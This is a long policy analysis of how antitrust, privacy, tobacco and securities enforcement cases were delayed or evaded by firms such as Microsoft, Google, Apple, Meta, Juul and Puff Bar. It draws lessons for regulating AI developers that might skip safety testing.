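A company that wants a stay has an incentive to predict ruin, and the courts mostly did not need to test that prediction. The opinions do not report the companies' sales after the orders took effect. They also cover only firms that refused to settle and could pay for an appeal, so they leave out firms that obeyed quietly, whether those firms lost half their customers or none.

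The courts also treated predictions about harm differently depending on who made them. In Moog's case, the FTC could infer harm to small customers from price differences and thin margins, even though the customers denied it. In United Biscuit, only one of the 11 store owners whose answers the examiner summarized plainly said that getting smaller discounts than a competitor would hurt his business, and the court again preferred the FTC's judgment. Universal-Rundle asked the Supreme Court to draw a similar inference about its own sales, and failed. The courts had a legal reason for the difference, since the Clayton Act forbids discrimination that *may* harm competition, while a firm seeking a stay has to show that the FTC was unreasonable. Even so, a firm's failure to win a stay is poor evidence that the order would not have harmed it.

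Niehoff's fears were at least plausible. The hearing examiner found that price was the most important factor in selling parts to jobbers, and often the only one they considered. In Tsoy's model, a firm loses most by going first when customers see the products as interchangeable, as these jobbers seem to have done.

The defense of meeting competition, however, gave these firms some protection. A firm under a price discrimination order can match a rival's better offer to a customer. An AI developer under an order to test its models would have no obvious equivalent, because a regulator could hardly let it skip the tests whenever a competitor offered an untested model.

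### How the FTC chose between one firm and many

Because the courts left the choice to the FTC, its own policy mattered a great deal, and two of its commissioners described how they thought about it. Tait, speaking two years after *Moog*, accepted that an order against one firm could put it at a disadvantage. But he said no company should complain about being singled out unless it had done its best to help the FTC stop the same practice among its competitors. Universal-Rundle would not have met that condition, because it had stayed silent for four years.

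Requiring evidence from firms that ask for equal treatment can help a regulator enforce its rules. A firm under investigation often knows more about its competitors' practices than the regulator does, and wants them to face the same restrictions. Universal-Rundle eventually gave the FTC evidence about two competitors. By the Seventh Circuit's account, this led the Justice Department's antitrust division to investigate both.

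Tait also thought a company asking for delay had a weaker claim if a competitor was already obeying an order, and that fairness might favor the competitor. But he could imagine exceptions, such as a case where the FTC accuses twelve competitors, one accepts an order at once, and the other eleven want a test case on a genuine legal question. Tait suggested that, depending on how the practice affected the public, the FTC might suspend the first firm's obligations until the test case ended, so that it wouldn't be the only one to suffer for cooperating.

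By 1965, according to MacIntyre, the agency wanted to move away from individual cases. Staff who recommended a complaint against one company now had to say whether the practice was widespread in its industry. If it was, they had to propose a plan for dealing with it across the industry.

He also explained how the old pattern had arisen. Price discrimination is mostly hidden, so the FTC usually heard of it when a competitor or customer complained. Investigating one company then turned up others, and the cases started at different times. This may explain why the FTC sometimes pursued a firm as unlikely as Universal-Rundle. An agency trying to make an example of a firm would more naturally have started with the market leader or the worst offender, as MacIntyre described that strategy.

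The FTC had several ways to deal with a whole industry, and MacIntyre's account suggests that each worked best under different conditions:

| Tool | How it worked | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Special reports | Companies had to answer written questions about their practices | They produced evidence, but did not stop anyone |
| Trade practice rules | The FTC explained the law to an industry, usually at its request, so that firms could stop together | Compliance was largely voluntary |
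| Trade regulation rules, from 1962 | The FTC made findings of fact that it could rely on in later cases | They suited narrow issues, and worked badly against secret, sporadic violations |
| Many complaints at once | The FTC sought orders against all significant offenders | They took the most preparation, and businesses called them harassment |

The special reports were an efficient way to find violations. In the garment investigation, the FTC required 232 large buyers to name the manufacturers that had paid them allowances and state the amounts. It then sent its questions to the 250 manufacturers that had paid the most to the greatest number of buyers, and later to about 60 more. An AI regulator could similarly ask developers' large business customers what the developers had told them about safety testing.

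The same investigation provides some evidence against relying on general deterrence. The FTC sought orders against every significant offender only after it had tried trade practice rules, published guides and cases against selected suppliers. MacIntyre said none of these had visibly improved matters. The evidence is weak because he gave no figures and the FTC was explaining why it needed a bigger program, but it does come from an agency that had tried individual cases in the same industry.

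Industry-wide action can also become a reason for an agency to delay. In December 1964 the FTC opened an inquiry into the whole gasoline market and dismissed the gasoline cases awaiting its decision. MacIntyre dissented, arguing that findings from those cases could have given the inquiry a head start. The FTC had promised only to hold hearings, so it gave up cases against particular companies without committing itself to any rule in their place.

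### Rules and notices that reach other firms

The FTC has two ways to expose many firms to penalties without bringing a full case against each. Both now cover only unfair or deceptive practices towards consumers, so they would not have solved the problem in Universal-Rundle's case, which concerned price discrimination.

The trade regulation rule is one kind of ex ante rule. Since 1975, section 18 of the FTC Act has been the FTC's only authority under that act to make rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Before it starts making a rule, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent. It must also offer informal hearings, in which interested parties have limited rights to cross-examine.

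The other is the FTC's power under section 5(m)(1)(B) of the same act to seek penalties from firms that were not parties to a litigated case. The FTC prepares to use this power by sending those firms a penalty-offence notice. If one of five developers fought a complaint about advertising safety tests it never ran, and lost, such a notice would expose the other four to civil penalties if they kept making the same claim.

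The notice imposes no penalty, so the FTC still has to obtain one in court. There it must prove that the developer actually knew the practice was unlawful. That is harder than enforcing a trade regulation rule, which requires only that the circumstances fairly implied such knowledge. According to the FTC's 2025 overview, a firm that breaks such a rule may also have to compensate consumers, regardless of what it knew.

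A notice also depends on what the first case decided. If the FTC ruled only on false claims about tests, a developer that skipped the tests and kept quiet about it could argue that the decision did not apply. The FTC would need a separate ruling that selling an untested model was itself unfair.

The earlier example of four developers that each gained $20 million a month assumed that the other three stopped when the first case ended. Penalty-offence notices would make that assumption more realistic. But they would not shorten the first case, and the other three could keep everything they earned while it lasted.

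## How long antitrust cases took and what happened meanwhile

There is little record of what happened in the market during the FTC's price discrimination cases, but antitrust cases against large technology companies are better documented. The table gives durations in whole months, starting from the lawsuit in American cases and from the opening of formal proceedings in EU cases.

| Case | Opened | First decision | Remedy | Last appeal | Opening to first decision | Opening to end |
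|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US v. IBM | January 1969 | None | None | None | – | 13 years |
| US v. Microsoft | May 1998 | April 2000 | November 2002 | June 2004 | 1 year 11 months | 6 years 1 month |
| US v. Google (search) | October 2020 | August 2024 | Ordered in 2025, not fully in place by October 2026 | Pending | 3 years 10 months | Over 6 years so far |
| EU, Google Shopping | November 2010 | June 2017 | September 2017 | September 2024 | 6 years 7 months | 13 years 10 months |
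| EU, Intel | July 2007 | May 2009 | May 2009 | October 2024 | 1 year 10 months | 17 years 3 months |

Some of these cases are famous partly because they took so long. The European Court of Auditors calculated an average of about four years, which is a better guide to an ordinary EU case but covers only the time up to the first decision. In both EU cases in the table, the appeals took longer than everything before them.

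A long appeal matters more when the firm does not have to obey the order in the meantime. In the EU, an appeal does not suspend the Commission's order unless a court grants a suspension, so Google had to change its shopping results in 2017, seven years before it lost its final appeal. But it did not pay the fine in cash until 2024, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a legal note from its parent company, Alphabet. In Microsoft's case, the trial judge ordered a breakup in June 2000 but suspended the order during the appeal, and a higher court overturned it a year later.

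The Justice Department accused IBM of monopolizing the market for general-purpose computers, but the trial began only in 1975. In January 1982 the department's head of antitrust, William Baxter, dropped the case as without merit before the court had ruled. By then IBM was selling personal computers, which did not exist when the suit began.

### Google Shopping

The EU's case against Google concerned Google's price comparison service, which the company showed at the top of its search results while pushing competing services down. Google kept doing this during the investigation. In 2013 and 2014 it offered three sets of commitments that would have ended the case without a finding against it. The Commission came close to accepting the third, but changed its mind after hearing from the companies that had complained.

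When the Commission announced its decision in June 2017, it said traffic to Google's service had grown 45-fold in the United Kingdom and 35-fold in Germany since the practice began. It also found that traffic to certain rival sites had dropped suddenly, by 85 percent in the United Kingdom and by up to 92 percent in Germany. Some rivals had recovered part of their traffic, but never all of it. These figures overstate the harm caused by the delay, because the practice began in both countries in 2008, more than two years before the case opened.

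Google then had 90 days to start treating rival comparison sites the same as its own service. It let them bid for places in the box of product ads at the top of the page, and made its own service bid too. A site that had lost most of its visitors could return to the top of the page if it could afford the bids.

The 2017 order covered only comparison shopping. The EU later wrote a general ban on self-preferencing into the Digital Markets Act, and the Commission soon investigated Google under it (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). In July 2026, more than 15 years after opening the first case, the Commission found that Google was favoring its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results. Google may have obeyed the 2017 order, since the new finding applies a different law to a redesigned results page, but the order didn't settle how Google should treat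 its competitors.

### Did Microsoft restrain itself?

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, mainly for using its Windows monopoly against Netscape, whose web browser threatened to become a rival platform for software. About five weeks later, Microsoft released Windows 98 with its own browser, Internet Explorer, built in. AOL agreed to buy Netscape that November, just over a month into the trial.

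By the time the remedy arrived in November 2002, Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of the browser market. The remedy stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software and required it to share technical information with other developers. This came too late to save Netscape's browser division, which AOL closed in 2003.

Some writers still consider the case a success because they think Microsoft behaved better while the government was watching it. Tim Wu, a law professor, argues in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that Microsoft could have used Windows and its browser against the young Google much as it had against Netscape, and that the case held Microsoft back. If he is right, a case can restrain a company years before a court orders it to change, and delay does less harm than it seems to.

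Microsoft's treatment of Google supports this view. Microsoft never blocked Google, although most people reached it through Microsoft's browser. Bill Gates also said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted him, and that Microsoft would otherwise have won the market for phone operating systems. That shows the case hurt Microsoft, but not that Microsoft deliberately held back.

The evidence against Wu's argument is more specific. In 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had illegally withheld technical information from makers of rival server software since October 1998, and had illegally tied its media player to Windows since May 1999. Both dates fall after the American suit began. The suit may have made Microsoft careful about the kind of conduct the American judge was examining, but it did not make the company cautious in general.

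Wu makes a similar argument about IBM. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would sell software separately from its computers, which helped create an independent software industry. IBM had been planning the change before the lawsuit, though perhaps because it expected to be sued.

### The American search case

The Justice Department sued Google for paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. By the time he chose the remedies a year later, many people were asking their questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which did not exist when the suit began. He had to take this new competition into account, and he ordered Google to give competitors some of its data and search results.

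*Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that enforcers want the appeals court to reverse a ruling that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states argue that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). They are a party to the case, but the mechanism they describe is plausible, because a company that keeps earning from a practice during a long case can spend the money on strengthening its position. Google has also appealed and maintains that it earned its dominance (Koenig, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*, 2026).

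The Justice Department and Google asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as soon as December 9, 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). At a hearing on October 30, the trial judge said he was increasingly concerned that preparations for the data and search remedies were dragging on nearly a year after his final mandates (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

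### What appeals are for

Intel's case is a good argument against responding to these delays by making regulators' decisions harder to appeal. In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for giving computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or nearly all their processors from it, and for paying some of them to delay or cancel products that used chips from its competitor AMD.

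The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, upheld the whole decision in 2014. In 2017 the Court of Justice sent the case back because the lower court had not examined Intel's objections to the Commission's economic analysis. The Commission had tried to show that a competitor as efficient as Intel could not have matched the rebates without losing money. In 2022 the General Court examined this analysis, found serious errors, and annulled the finding on rebates and the entire fine. The Court of Justice agreed in October 2024.

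The courts upheld the finding about Intel's payments to delay or cancel products. The Commission issued a new fine of about €376 million for those payments in 2023, and the General Court cut it to about €237 million in December 2025. Without a right of appeal, Intel would have paid over €800 million more.

Courts can make mistakes too, and correcting them takes further appeals. In 2019 the Commission fined Google €1.49 billion over its contracts with websites that carried its ads. The General Court agreed with much of the decision but annulled the fine. In November 2026 the advocate general Juliane Kokott, who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that the General Court had been wrong to find the Commission's proof inadequate (Hancock, 2026, *Alphabet-Aktie steigt trotzdem*). Her opinion doesn't bind the Court of Justice, so more than seven years after the fine, it was still unclear whether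 Google owed it.

### Rivals as victims

Each of these cases concerned one dominant company accused of harming its rivals. AMD, Netscape and the comparison shopping sites wanted the authorities to act quickly and had a strong reason to supply evidence. In AI safety, a developer's rivals may be skipping the same tests. If so, they would benefit from a slow case and have little reason to report the practice.

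The antitrust cases are therefore good evidence of how long a rich company can keep a case going and what it may do in the meantime, but almost no evidence of whether other offenders keep breaking the rules until enforcers reach them. Moog's and Universal-Rundle's cases are closer to the AI example in this respect, because both companies said their competitors gave similar discounts.

The AI market also moves faster. Microsoft released about two or three versions of Windows during its antitrust case, whereas AI developers release new models several times a year.

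### The EU's attempt to shorten cases

By 2020 the EU's own auditor, the European Court of Auditors, was dissatisfied with the length of antitrust cases. It also pointed out that the Commission could act only after a competition problem had appeared, and that the Commission had never assessed whether its fines, which were among the highest in the world, deterred anyone.

The Digital Markets Act removes some of the slowest steps. In an ordinary abuse-of-dominance case, the Commission has to define a market, prove that the company dominates it and analyze the effects of its conduct. Under the act, the Commission designates platforms as "gatekeepers", mainly because of their size, and each gatekeeper must obey a fixed list of duties. Lawmakers objected to case-by-case enforcement, and they were also concerned that competition law could miss powerful platforms that were not legally dominant.

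The act asks the Commission to try to decide non-compliance cases within 12 months. The first results were mixed:

| | Apple, App Store | Google, search | Google, Play Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | March 2024 | March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Case opened | March 2024 | March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Preliminary findings | June 2024 | March 2025 | March 2025 |
| Decision | April 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
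| Opening to decision | 13 months | 28 months | 28 months |
| Fine | €500 million | €460 million | €430 million |

Apple's case nearly met the target, and Google's cases took more than twice the target time. But 28 months is only about a third of the time the Commission took to decide Google Shopping, which concerned the same company and a very similar practice. This comparison somewhat overstates how much faster the new law is, because by 2024 the Commission had been studying Google's search results for more than 13 years. On the other hand, the new search case covered many more services, including flights, translation and games.

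Both companies also changed their practices before the Commission opened any case. Google redesigned its results page to give comparison sites more prominence, and Apple announced in January 2024 that it would allow alternative app stores. The Commission later found that neither company had done enough, but an antitrust investigation would probably not have produced these changes so early.

Slow answers from Google explain little of the 28 months that the search case took. According to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the Commission sent Google four requests for information between May and August 2024, and Google finished answering on September 9. The Commission issued its preliminary findings six months later and its decision 16 months after that. In its March 2025 compliance report, Google confirmed that it had made no further changes to its search measures in the first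 year. By July 2026 it had proposed several changes and begun testing them, so its cooperation may explain some of the later delay.

Politics may have contributed too. Kirkwood mentions reports that the Commission held back the decision because it was worried about President Trump's reaction, although EU officials denied a link to trade tensions. An ex ante rule reduces what a regulator has to prove but can't protect a case from political pressure.

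The duties began to apply to Apple and Google on the same day, but the Commission decided their cases 15 months apart. Both companies had restricted how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, a practice known as anti-steering. From April 2025 to July 2026, only Apple was under an order to stop.

Apple's fine did not bring Google into full compliance. In July 2026, the Commission still found that Google restricted developers too much and charged excessive fees, though it acknowledged "good progress" (IT-Online, *Google hit with $1bn fine in Europe*, 2026). Apple's fine may have contributed to that progress, but Google had received its own preliminary findings a month before Apple was fined, so the two effects cannot be separated.

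### After the decisions

Apple took longer to settle on new terms than the Commission took to decide the case. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes how Apple accompanied each concession with new terms that helped it keep its position. For example, when Apple first allowed alternative app stores, it also began charging €0.50 for each first annual installation of an app beyond the first million.

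In August 2026 Apple (2026) announced another set of terms, which it said resolved its disagreements with the Commission. The terms took effect on October 1, more than 17 months after the fine and almost 31 months after the duties began to apply. Apple now charges a standard 15 percent when an app sends a customer to an outside website to pay, and 26 percent when the customer pays through Apple, according to *Apple revamps EU App Store fees to resolve regulatory dispute* (Avcioglu, 2026).

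Eighteen organizations representing app developers and digital businesses say Apple's 15 percent fee breaks the law because the act entitles developers to promote outside offers free of charge. PocketGamer.biz's *Apple’s new EU App Store terms face backlash from game and app developer groups* reports that they want the Commission to consult affected businesses and formally conclude the cases. Their reading of the act may be too strict, since the Commission accepted some fee in Google's case for helping a developer find a new customer. Hancock (2026), in *Apple ändert in der EU Konditionen für Entwickler*, reported that a Commission spokesperson welcomed Apple's terms and promised to monitor them, but that is much weaker than a formal decision that Apple complies.

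Google had 60 days to comply with the July 2026 decisions. On October 14, about three weeks after the deadline, a Commission spokesman said that talks were continuing and declined to predict the result, according to Späthling's *EU macht Ernst*. If Google's changes are inadequate, the Commission can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover. The talks also have to cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, which add AI-generated answers to search and were not offered in the EU when the case began.

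The Commission has moved faster when it has told a gatekeeper what to do instead of proving a breach. In January 2026 it began to specify how Google must open Android to competing AI assistants and share anonymized search data with competitors, and it issued final orders in July. Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026) reports that the search-data order applies from January 2027 and the Android order from July 2027. Google will have been subject to the underlying duties for almost three years before the first order applies.

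### Appeals under the new law

The Digital Markets Act has not made the courts much faster. On July 8, 2026, the General Court upheld Apple's designation as a gatekeeper, which the Commission had made 34 months earlier, and Apple could still appeal on points of law, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Apple is contesting its €500 million fine in a separate case, according to Reporter.gr's *Ήττα της Apple στο Ευρωπαϊκό Δικαστήριο για App Store και iOS*. Google appealed the orders on Android and search data on September 28, 2026.

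So far, the companies have had to obey while they appeal. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Macfarlanes, found only one ruling on a request to suspend obligations under the act. The General Court refused that request, made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, because the company had not shown concrete, irreversible harm.

Google has also asked the General Court to suspend an order, reportedly the one to share search data. Macfarlanes thinks Google's position may be stronger than ByteDance's, because Google could not take the data back if it later won its appeal. Google would still have to prove serious and irreparable harm, and the court would weigh that harm against the public interest in enforcing the act. In earlier cases of this kind, the court ruled within about three months. At that pace, Google would have an answer around the end of 2026, just before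 the data-sharing duty begins.

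## How firms evaded action aimed at one company or product

A firm can keep a disputed practice going without a court's suspension. In the American e-cigarette market, competitors took over sales of flavors the leading brand had dropped under pressure. Meta kept showing personalized ads in Europe by changing its legal justification when regulators rejected the previous one. Two American cryptocurrency companies fought their cases until a new administration changed the policy. These cases are well known because enforcement ran into trouble, so they can show how firms get around it but not how often.

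### Disposable e-cigarettes take Juul's place

Since 2016, American law has required companies to get authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any e-cigarette not already on sale in early 2007. The agency put off enforcing this for several years, so companies openly sold unauthorized products. The most popular was Juul, a small device with replaceable cartridges of flavored liquid. Between 2017 and 2019, the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7 to 27.5 percent.

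In January 2020 the FDA announced that from February 6 it would prioritize enforcement against cartridge e-cigarettes in any flavor except tobacco and menthol (*Enforcement Priorities for Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) and Other Deemed Products*, 2020, revised in April). Juul sold this kind of product, and a single cartridge brand held about 70 percent of the market.

The definition of a cartridge product left out self-contained disposables. These were just as illegal without authorization, and the FDA kept the right to act against them at any time, especially if their makers marketed them to minors. But it admitted that it could not act against every illegal product. After commenters warned that teenagers would switch to mint and menthol if other flavors disappeared, the FDA added mint to its list of targets, but it did not close off a switch from cartridges to disposables.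 Anti-vaping groups warned about this for months, according to CBS News' *FDA Calls For Removal Of Fruity, Disposable Puff Bar Vapes*.

The switch was large. Wang, Neff and colleagues (2020), in *E-cigarette Use Among Middle and High School Students*, reported these results from a national survey of students:

| High-school students | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days | 27.5% (4.11 million) | 19.6% (3.02 million) |
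| Share of these users who mostly used disposables | 2.4% | 26.5% |
| Number who mostly used disposables | About 100,000 | 790,000 |

Disposables gained roughly 690,000 high-school users, but the total number of users fell by more than a million, so disposables replaced only part of what other devices lost. The FDA's policy doesn't explain the whole decline, because Congress had raised the minimum purchase age to 21 in December 2019, and an outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries had killed at least 54 people by then.

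The switch to disposables began before the policy took effect. The survey ran from January 16 to March 16, 2020, starting three weeks before the policy did. Juul had already withdrawn its fruit and mint flavors in stages during 2018 and 2019, under pressure from regulators and the public. *So Much for the Loophole*, published by Vaping360, a news site sympathetic to vaping, attributes the rise of Puff Bar, a disposable brand launched in 2019, largely to those withdrawals. The policy then kept Juul and other cartridge makers from returning to the flavors while disposable makers went on selling them. Monthly sales of fruit and candy disposables grew by 290 percent between February 2020 and November 2021, to 6.46 million devices, according to *An Assessment of Vape Shop Products in California before and after Implementation*.

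The disposable makers were evading the law rather than avoiding it, because they broke it and escaped the consequences, though they hid very little. The authorization rule already covered disposables, so the FDA's choice of target was probably a major cause of the evasion. If an AI regulator defined its first target by a technical feature of the leading developer's model, customers might similarly shift to models without that feature, provided they cared as little about it as teenagers did about cartridges.

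### Puff Bar changes its nicotine

The FDA sent Puff Bar a warning letter on July 20, 2020 (*Cool Clouds Distribution, Inc. d/b/a Puff Bar*, 2020). A week earlier, the brand's website had announced that it was suspending online sales in the United States. Vaping360 predicted that the seller would bring out similar products under a different name.

Puff Bar returned seven months later under its own name, telling subscribers "we're back!" in an email of February 19, 2021 (House Oversight Democrats, 2021). Its new disposables contained synthetic nicotine, made in a laboratory instead of extracted from tobacco. The law then defined a tobacco product as one "made or derived from tobacco", so Puff Bar claimed that federal and state tobacco laws did not apply.

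If the claim was true, this looks like avoidance, but there were two reasons for doubt. First, *Determining Synthetic Nicotine's Place in the Tobacco and Nicotine Regulation Landscape*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, noted that nobody had evaluated Puff Bar's claims about its nicotine. If the nicotine came from tobacco after all, Puff Bar was evading the old rule. Second, health groups including ACS CAN, the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, argued that synthetic nicotine was a drug. That would mean Puff Bar could not sell it without drug approval, and the FDA already had the power to stop it.

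In March 2022, Congress extended the legal definition of a tobacco product to cover products "containing nicotine from any source" (quoted in *Synthetic nicotine e-liquids sold in US online vape shops*). The change took effect on April 14, and Medical Xpress (2022) reported that it was aimed at Puff Bar and several other companies that had recently changed their formulas. Companies then had three more months before the FDA could act against products with pending applications. The new formula had given Puff Bar almost 17 months, counted from its return to the end of that period. Even then, Senator Durbin's office complained in a letter that some of the e-cigarettes most popular with children contained synthetic nicotine and were on the market illegally.

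Some manufacturers have since moved to chemicals that differ slightly from nicotine in structure. *An electronic cigarette pod system delivering 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic nicotine analog* describes one product that its seller marketed as "PMTA exempt", claiming that it needed no premarket tobacco application. *Toxicity, Chemistry, and Public Health Relevance of Emerging Nicotine Analog Vapes* names six manufacturers that use such substitutes to escape FDA review.

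The 2020 priorities explain why Puff Bar grew, but not why it changed its formula. The old definition of a tobacco product did not cover synthetic nicotine, so any manufacturer could have switched to it to avoid the rules. If the FDA had pursued all manufacturers at once, more of them would have had a reason to switch, and probably sooner. Only changing the rule or treating these products as drugs could have stopped companies from avoiding regulation this way.

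### E-cigarette enforcement since then

The FDA's experience since 2022 also shows that a broader legal power achieves little without the capacity to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026) that more than 6,000 e-cigarette products were on sale in the United States in June 2024, most of them unauthorized. The Justice Department took 88 civil and criminal actions over e-cigarettes in fiscal years 2022 through 2025. Fifty of these added a seller to a list of unregistered or noncompliant businesses.

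The government has put more effort into seizing shipments, which affects many sellers at once. Customs officers and other agencies seized more than 18 million units in one operation, according to *Operation Red Mist*, a press release from US Customs and Border Protection. Some shipments carried false descriptions of their contents. This was ordinary evasion, in which the breach is concealed, and the government responded with more inspection instead of a new definition.

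Manufacturers seem to be adapting to the seizures as well. On October 30, 2026, police and federal agents raided a warehouse complex near Los Angeles and found about 850,000 vapes and components, including Chinese brands such as Geek Bar. A worker there told the authorities that the factory had started operating earlier in 2026, and a person involved in the investigation told Reuters that the raid was the first evidence of major Chinese brands moving some production to the United States. The Straits Times' *US authorities raid factory making illegal Chinese vapes*, which reported the raid, also cites British American Tobacco's estimate that unauthorized devices make up about 70 percent of American vape sales. The company sells competing products, so it has an interest in a high figure. But it also says enforcement has started to help its sales, which suggests the seizures are having some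 effect.

Juul applied for authorization in 2020, received a refusal in 2022 that the FDA later withdrew, and obtained authorization for tobacco and menthol products in July 2025. During those five years, its competitors could sell flavored disposables without authorization. In 2025, 66.3 percent of the middle-school and high-school students who vaped mainly used disposables. But the number of young people who vape had fallen to its lowest level in more than a decade, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). The fact that one product replaced another is therefore poor evidence that the whole effort to reduce youth vaping failed.

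In May 2026 the FDA replaced its 2020 priorities with *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026). It said it lacked the resources to pursue every unauthorized product and would generally not act against those whose applications had passed its initial checks. Applications for flavored e-cigarettes also have to include data on the products' effect on public health. Two days before the change, the FDA was still denying on its website that it had any broad policy of this kind, according to Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy for Certain ENDS* (2026).

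The new policy may reverse the advantage that smaller sellers gained after 2020. Few applications reach scientific review, and a former FDA tobacco director told AP that large tobacco companies would benefit because they could afford the necessary studies. Pediatricians, health groups and parents have sued to overturn the policy, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. They argue that it lets companies bypass the review Congress required.

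### Meta changes its legal ground

In Europe, Meta itself continued the practice, so no rival had to take its place. Since May 25, 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required companies to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data. These include the user's consent, the company's need for the data to fulfil a contract with the user, and a legitimate interest of the company that the user's rights do not override.

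Meta, then called Facebook, decided that personalized ads were part of its contract with users, so it would not need to ask for separate consent. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained on the day the law took effect. Meta has used several arrangements since then:

| From | Meta's ground for personalized ads | How regulators and courts responded |
|---|---|---|
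| May 2018 | Contract | Ireland's regulator rejected it in December 2022 and fined Meta €390 million |
| April 2023 | Legitimate interest | The EU's Court of Justice rejected it in July 2023, and the European Data Protection Board called for an EU-wide ban in October |
| November 2023 | Consent, or a monthly fee for a version without ads | The Commission opened a case under the Digital Markets Act in March 2024 and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 |
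| November 2024 | The same choice at a lower price, plus a free option with "less personalized" ads | The Commission examined the new option, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to further changes |
| January 2026 | A new choice between full personalization and ads that use less personal data | The Commission said it would monitor how the choice worked |

The first change took regulators longest to resolve. Ireland's Data Protection Commission led the case because Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin. In October 2021 it proposed to accept the contract ground and fine Meta only for failing to explain its practices clearly. Regulators in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between them, overruled the Irish authority in December 2022. By then Meta had used the contract ground for more than four and a half years.

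The Irish decision gave Meta three months to make its ads comply with the GDPR, but did not require it to rely on consent. When the three months ended, Meta switched to legitimate interest. The next ruling came in an unrelated case, which began with a 2019 decision by the German competition authority. A German court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR, and the judges said that Meta could not use legitimate interest to justify these ads without users' consent. They added that a company could offer people who refused consent an equivalent service, for an appropriate fee if necessary. Meta relied on this remark when it introduced a paid version that autumn, at €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones.

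A small regulator provided some of the pressure for that change. In July 2023 Norway's data protection authority temporarily banned Meta from using either of the first two grounds for personalized ads in Norway. Meta said on August 1 that it intended to ask European users for consent, but it did not do so immediately, and from August 14 the Norwegians fined it one million kroner (about $100,000) a day. The European Data Protection Board extended the ban to the rest of the European Economic Area at Norway's request. This took less than four months because the GDPR has an urgent procedure for temporary national measures. But the Norwegians could also rely on the Irish decision and the new judgment, so they didn't have to investigate from the beginning.

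The consent-or-pay arrangement then required a new case under a different law. The Digital Markets Act requires large platforms to offer a less personalized but equivalent service to users who refuse to have their data combined. The Commission found that Meta broke this rule from March to November 2024 by making users choose between full personalization and a fee. Meta appealed. The Irish and EU fines totaled €590 million, while Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024 alone was about $165 billion.

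These arrangements are hard to call avoidance, because regulators or courts found that each of the first three broke a rule. Meta also published its legal grounds, so it was not concealing a breach. It still escaped the main consequence of the first decision for several months by moving to another unlawful ground, which fits the wider meaning of evasion. But Meta may have believed the contract ground was lawful, since the Irish regulator had been prepared to accept it.

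Acting against one firm at a time explains little of this result, because every social network could have made the same switch if Ireland had brought the same case against all of them. The more important weakness was that the case decided whether one legal ground was valid and left Meta to choose the next. A stronger order could have required Meta to stop personalizing ads until it obtained valid consent. Even that order would not have settled what counted as valid consent, which was the subject of the Digital Markets Act case.

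### Deadlines for cross-border cases

Some of the delay came from cooperation between national regulators. On the day it complained about Facebook, noyb also complained about Google, and France's regulator fined Google €50 million less than eight months later. The French regulator could act alone because Google's European headquarters in Ireland did not yet control the data processing. One day after the fine, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, a change it had announced the previous month, so future cases would normally go through Ireland.

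In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518 to speed up these cross-border cases. The lead regulator will normally have 15 months to complete an investigation, or 12 months under a simplified procedure. It can extend the 15-month limit by up to 12 months for complex cases. The rules apply from April 2027.

Ireland took more than 40 months to produce its draft decision on Facebook, so even the longest of these deadlines would have saved over a year. Another 14 months passed while regulators disagreed about the draft. The regulation tries to reduce such disagreements by making regulators share their views earlier. It does not stop a company from changing its legal basis after a decision, and a regulator may then need a new investigation with a new deadline.

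### Ripple, Coinbase and a change of government

Meta had to find a new argument after each defeat, but a company can also keep defending the same one and hope the regulator gives up. In December 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Ripple, which had sold more than $1.3 billion of a digital token called XRP. The SEC said XRP was a security, like a company's shares, so Ripple should have registered the sales and given buyers the information that securities law requires.

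The dispute depended on a test that the Supreme Court set in 1946 in a case about Florida orange groves. Under it, a transaction is generally a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. In July 2023 a federal judge, Analisa Torres, ruled that Ripple's sales to institutions met the test but its anonymous sales on exchanges did not. She later prohibited further violations and imposed a penalty of about $125 million; the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion.

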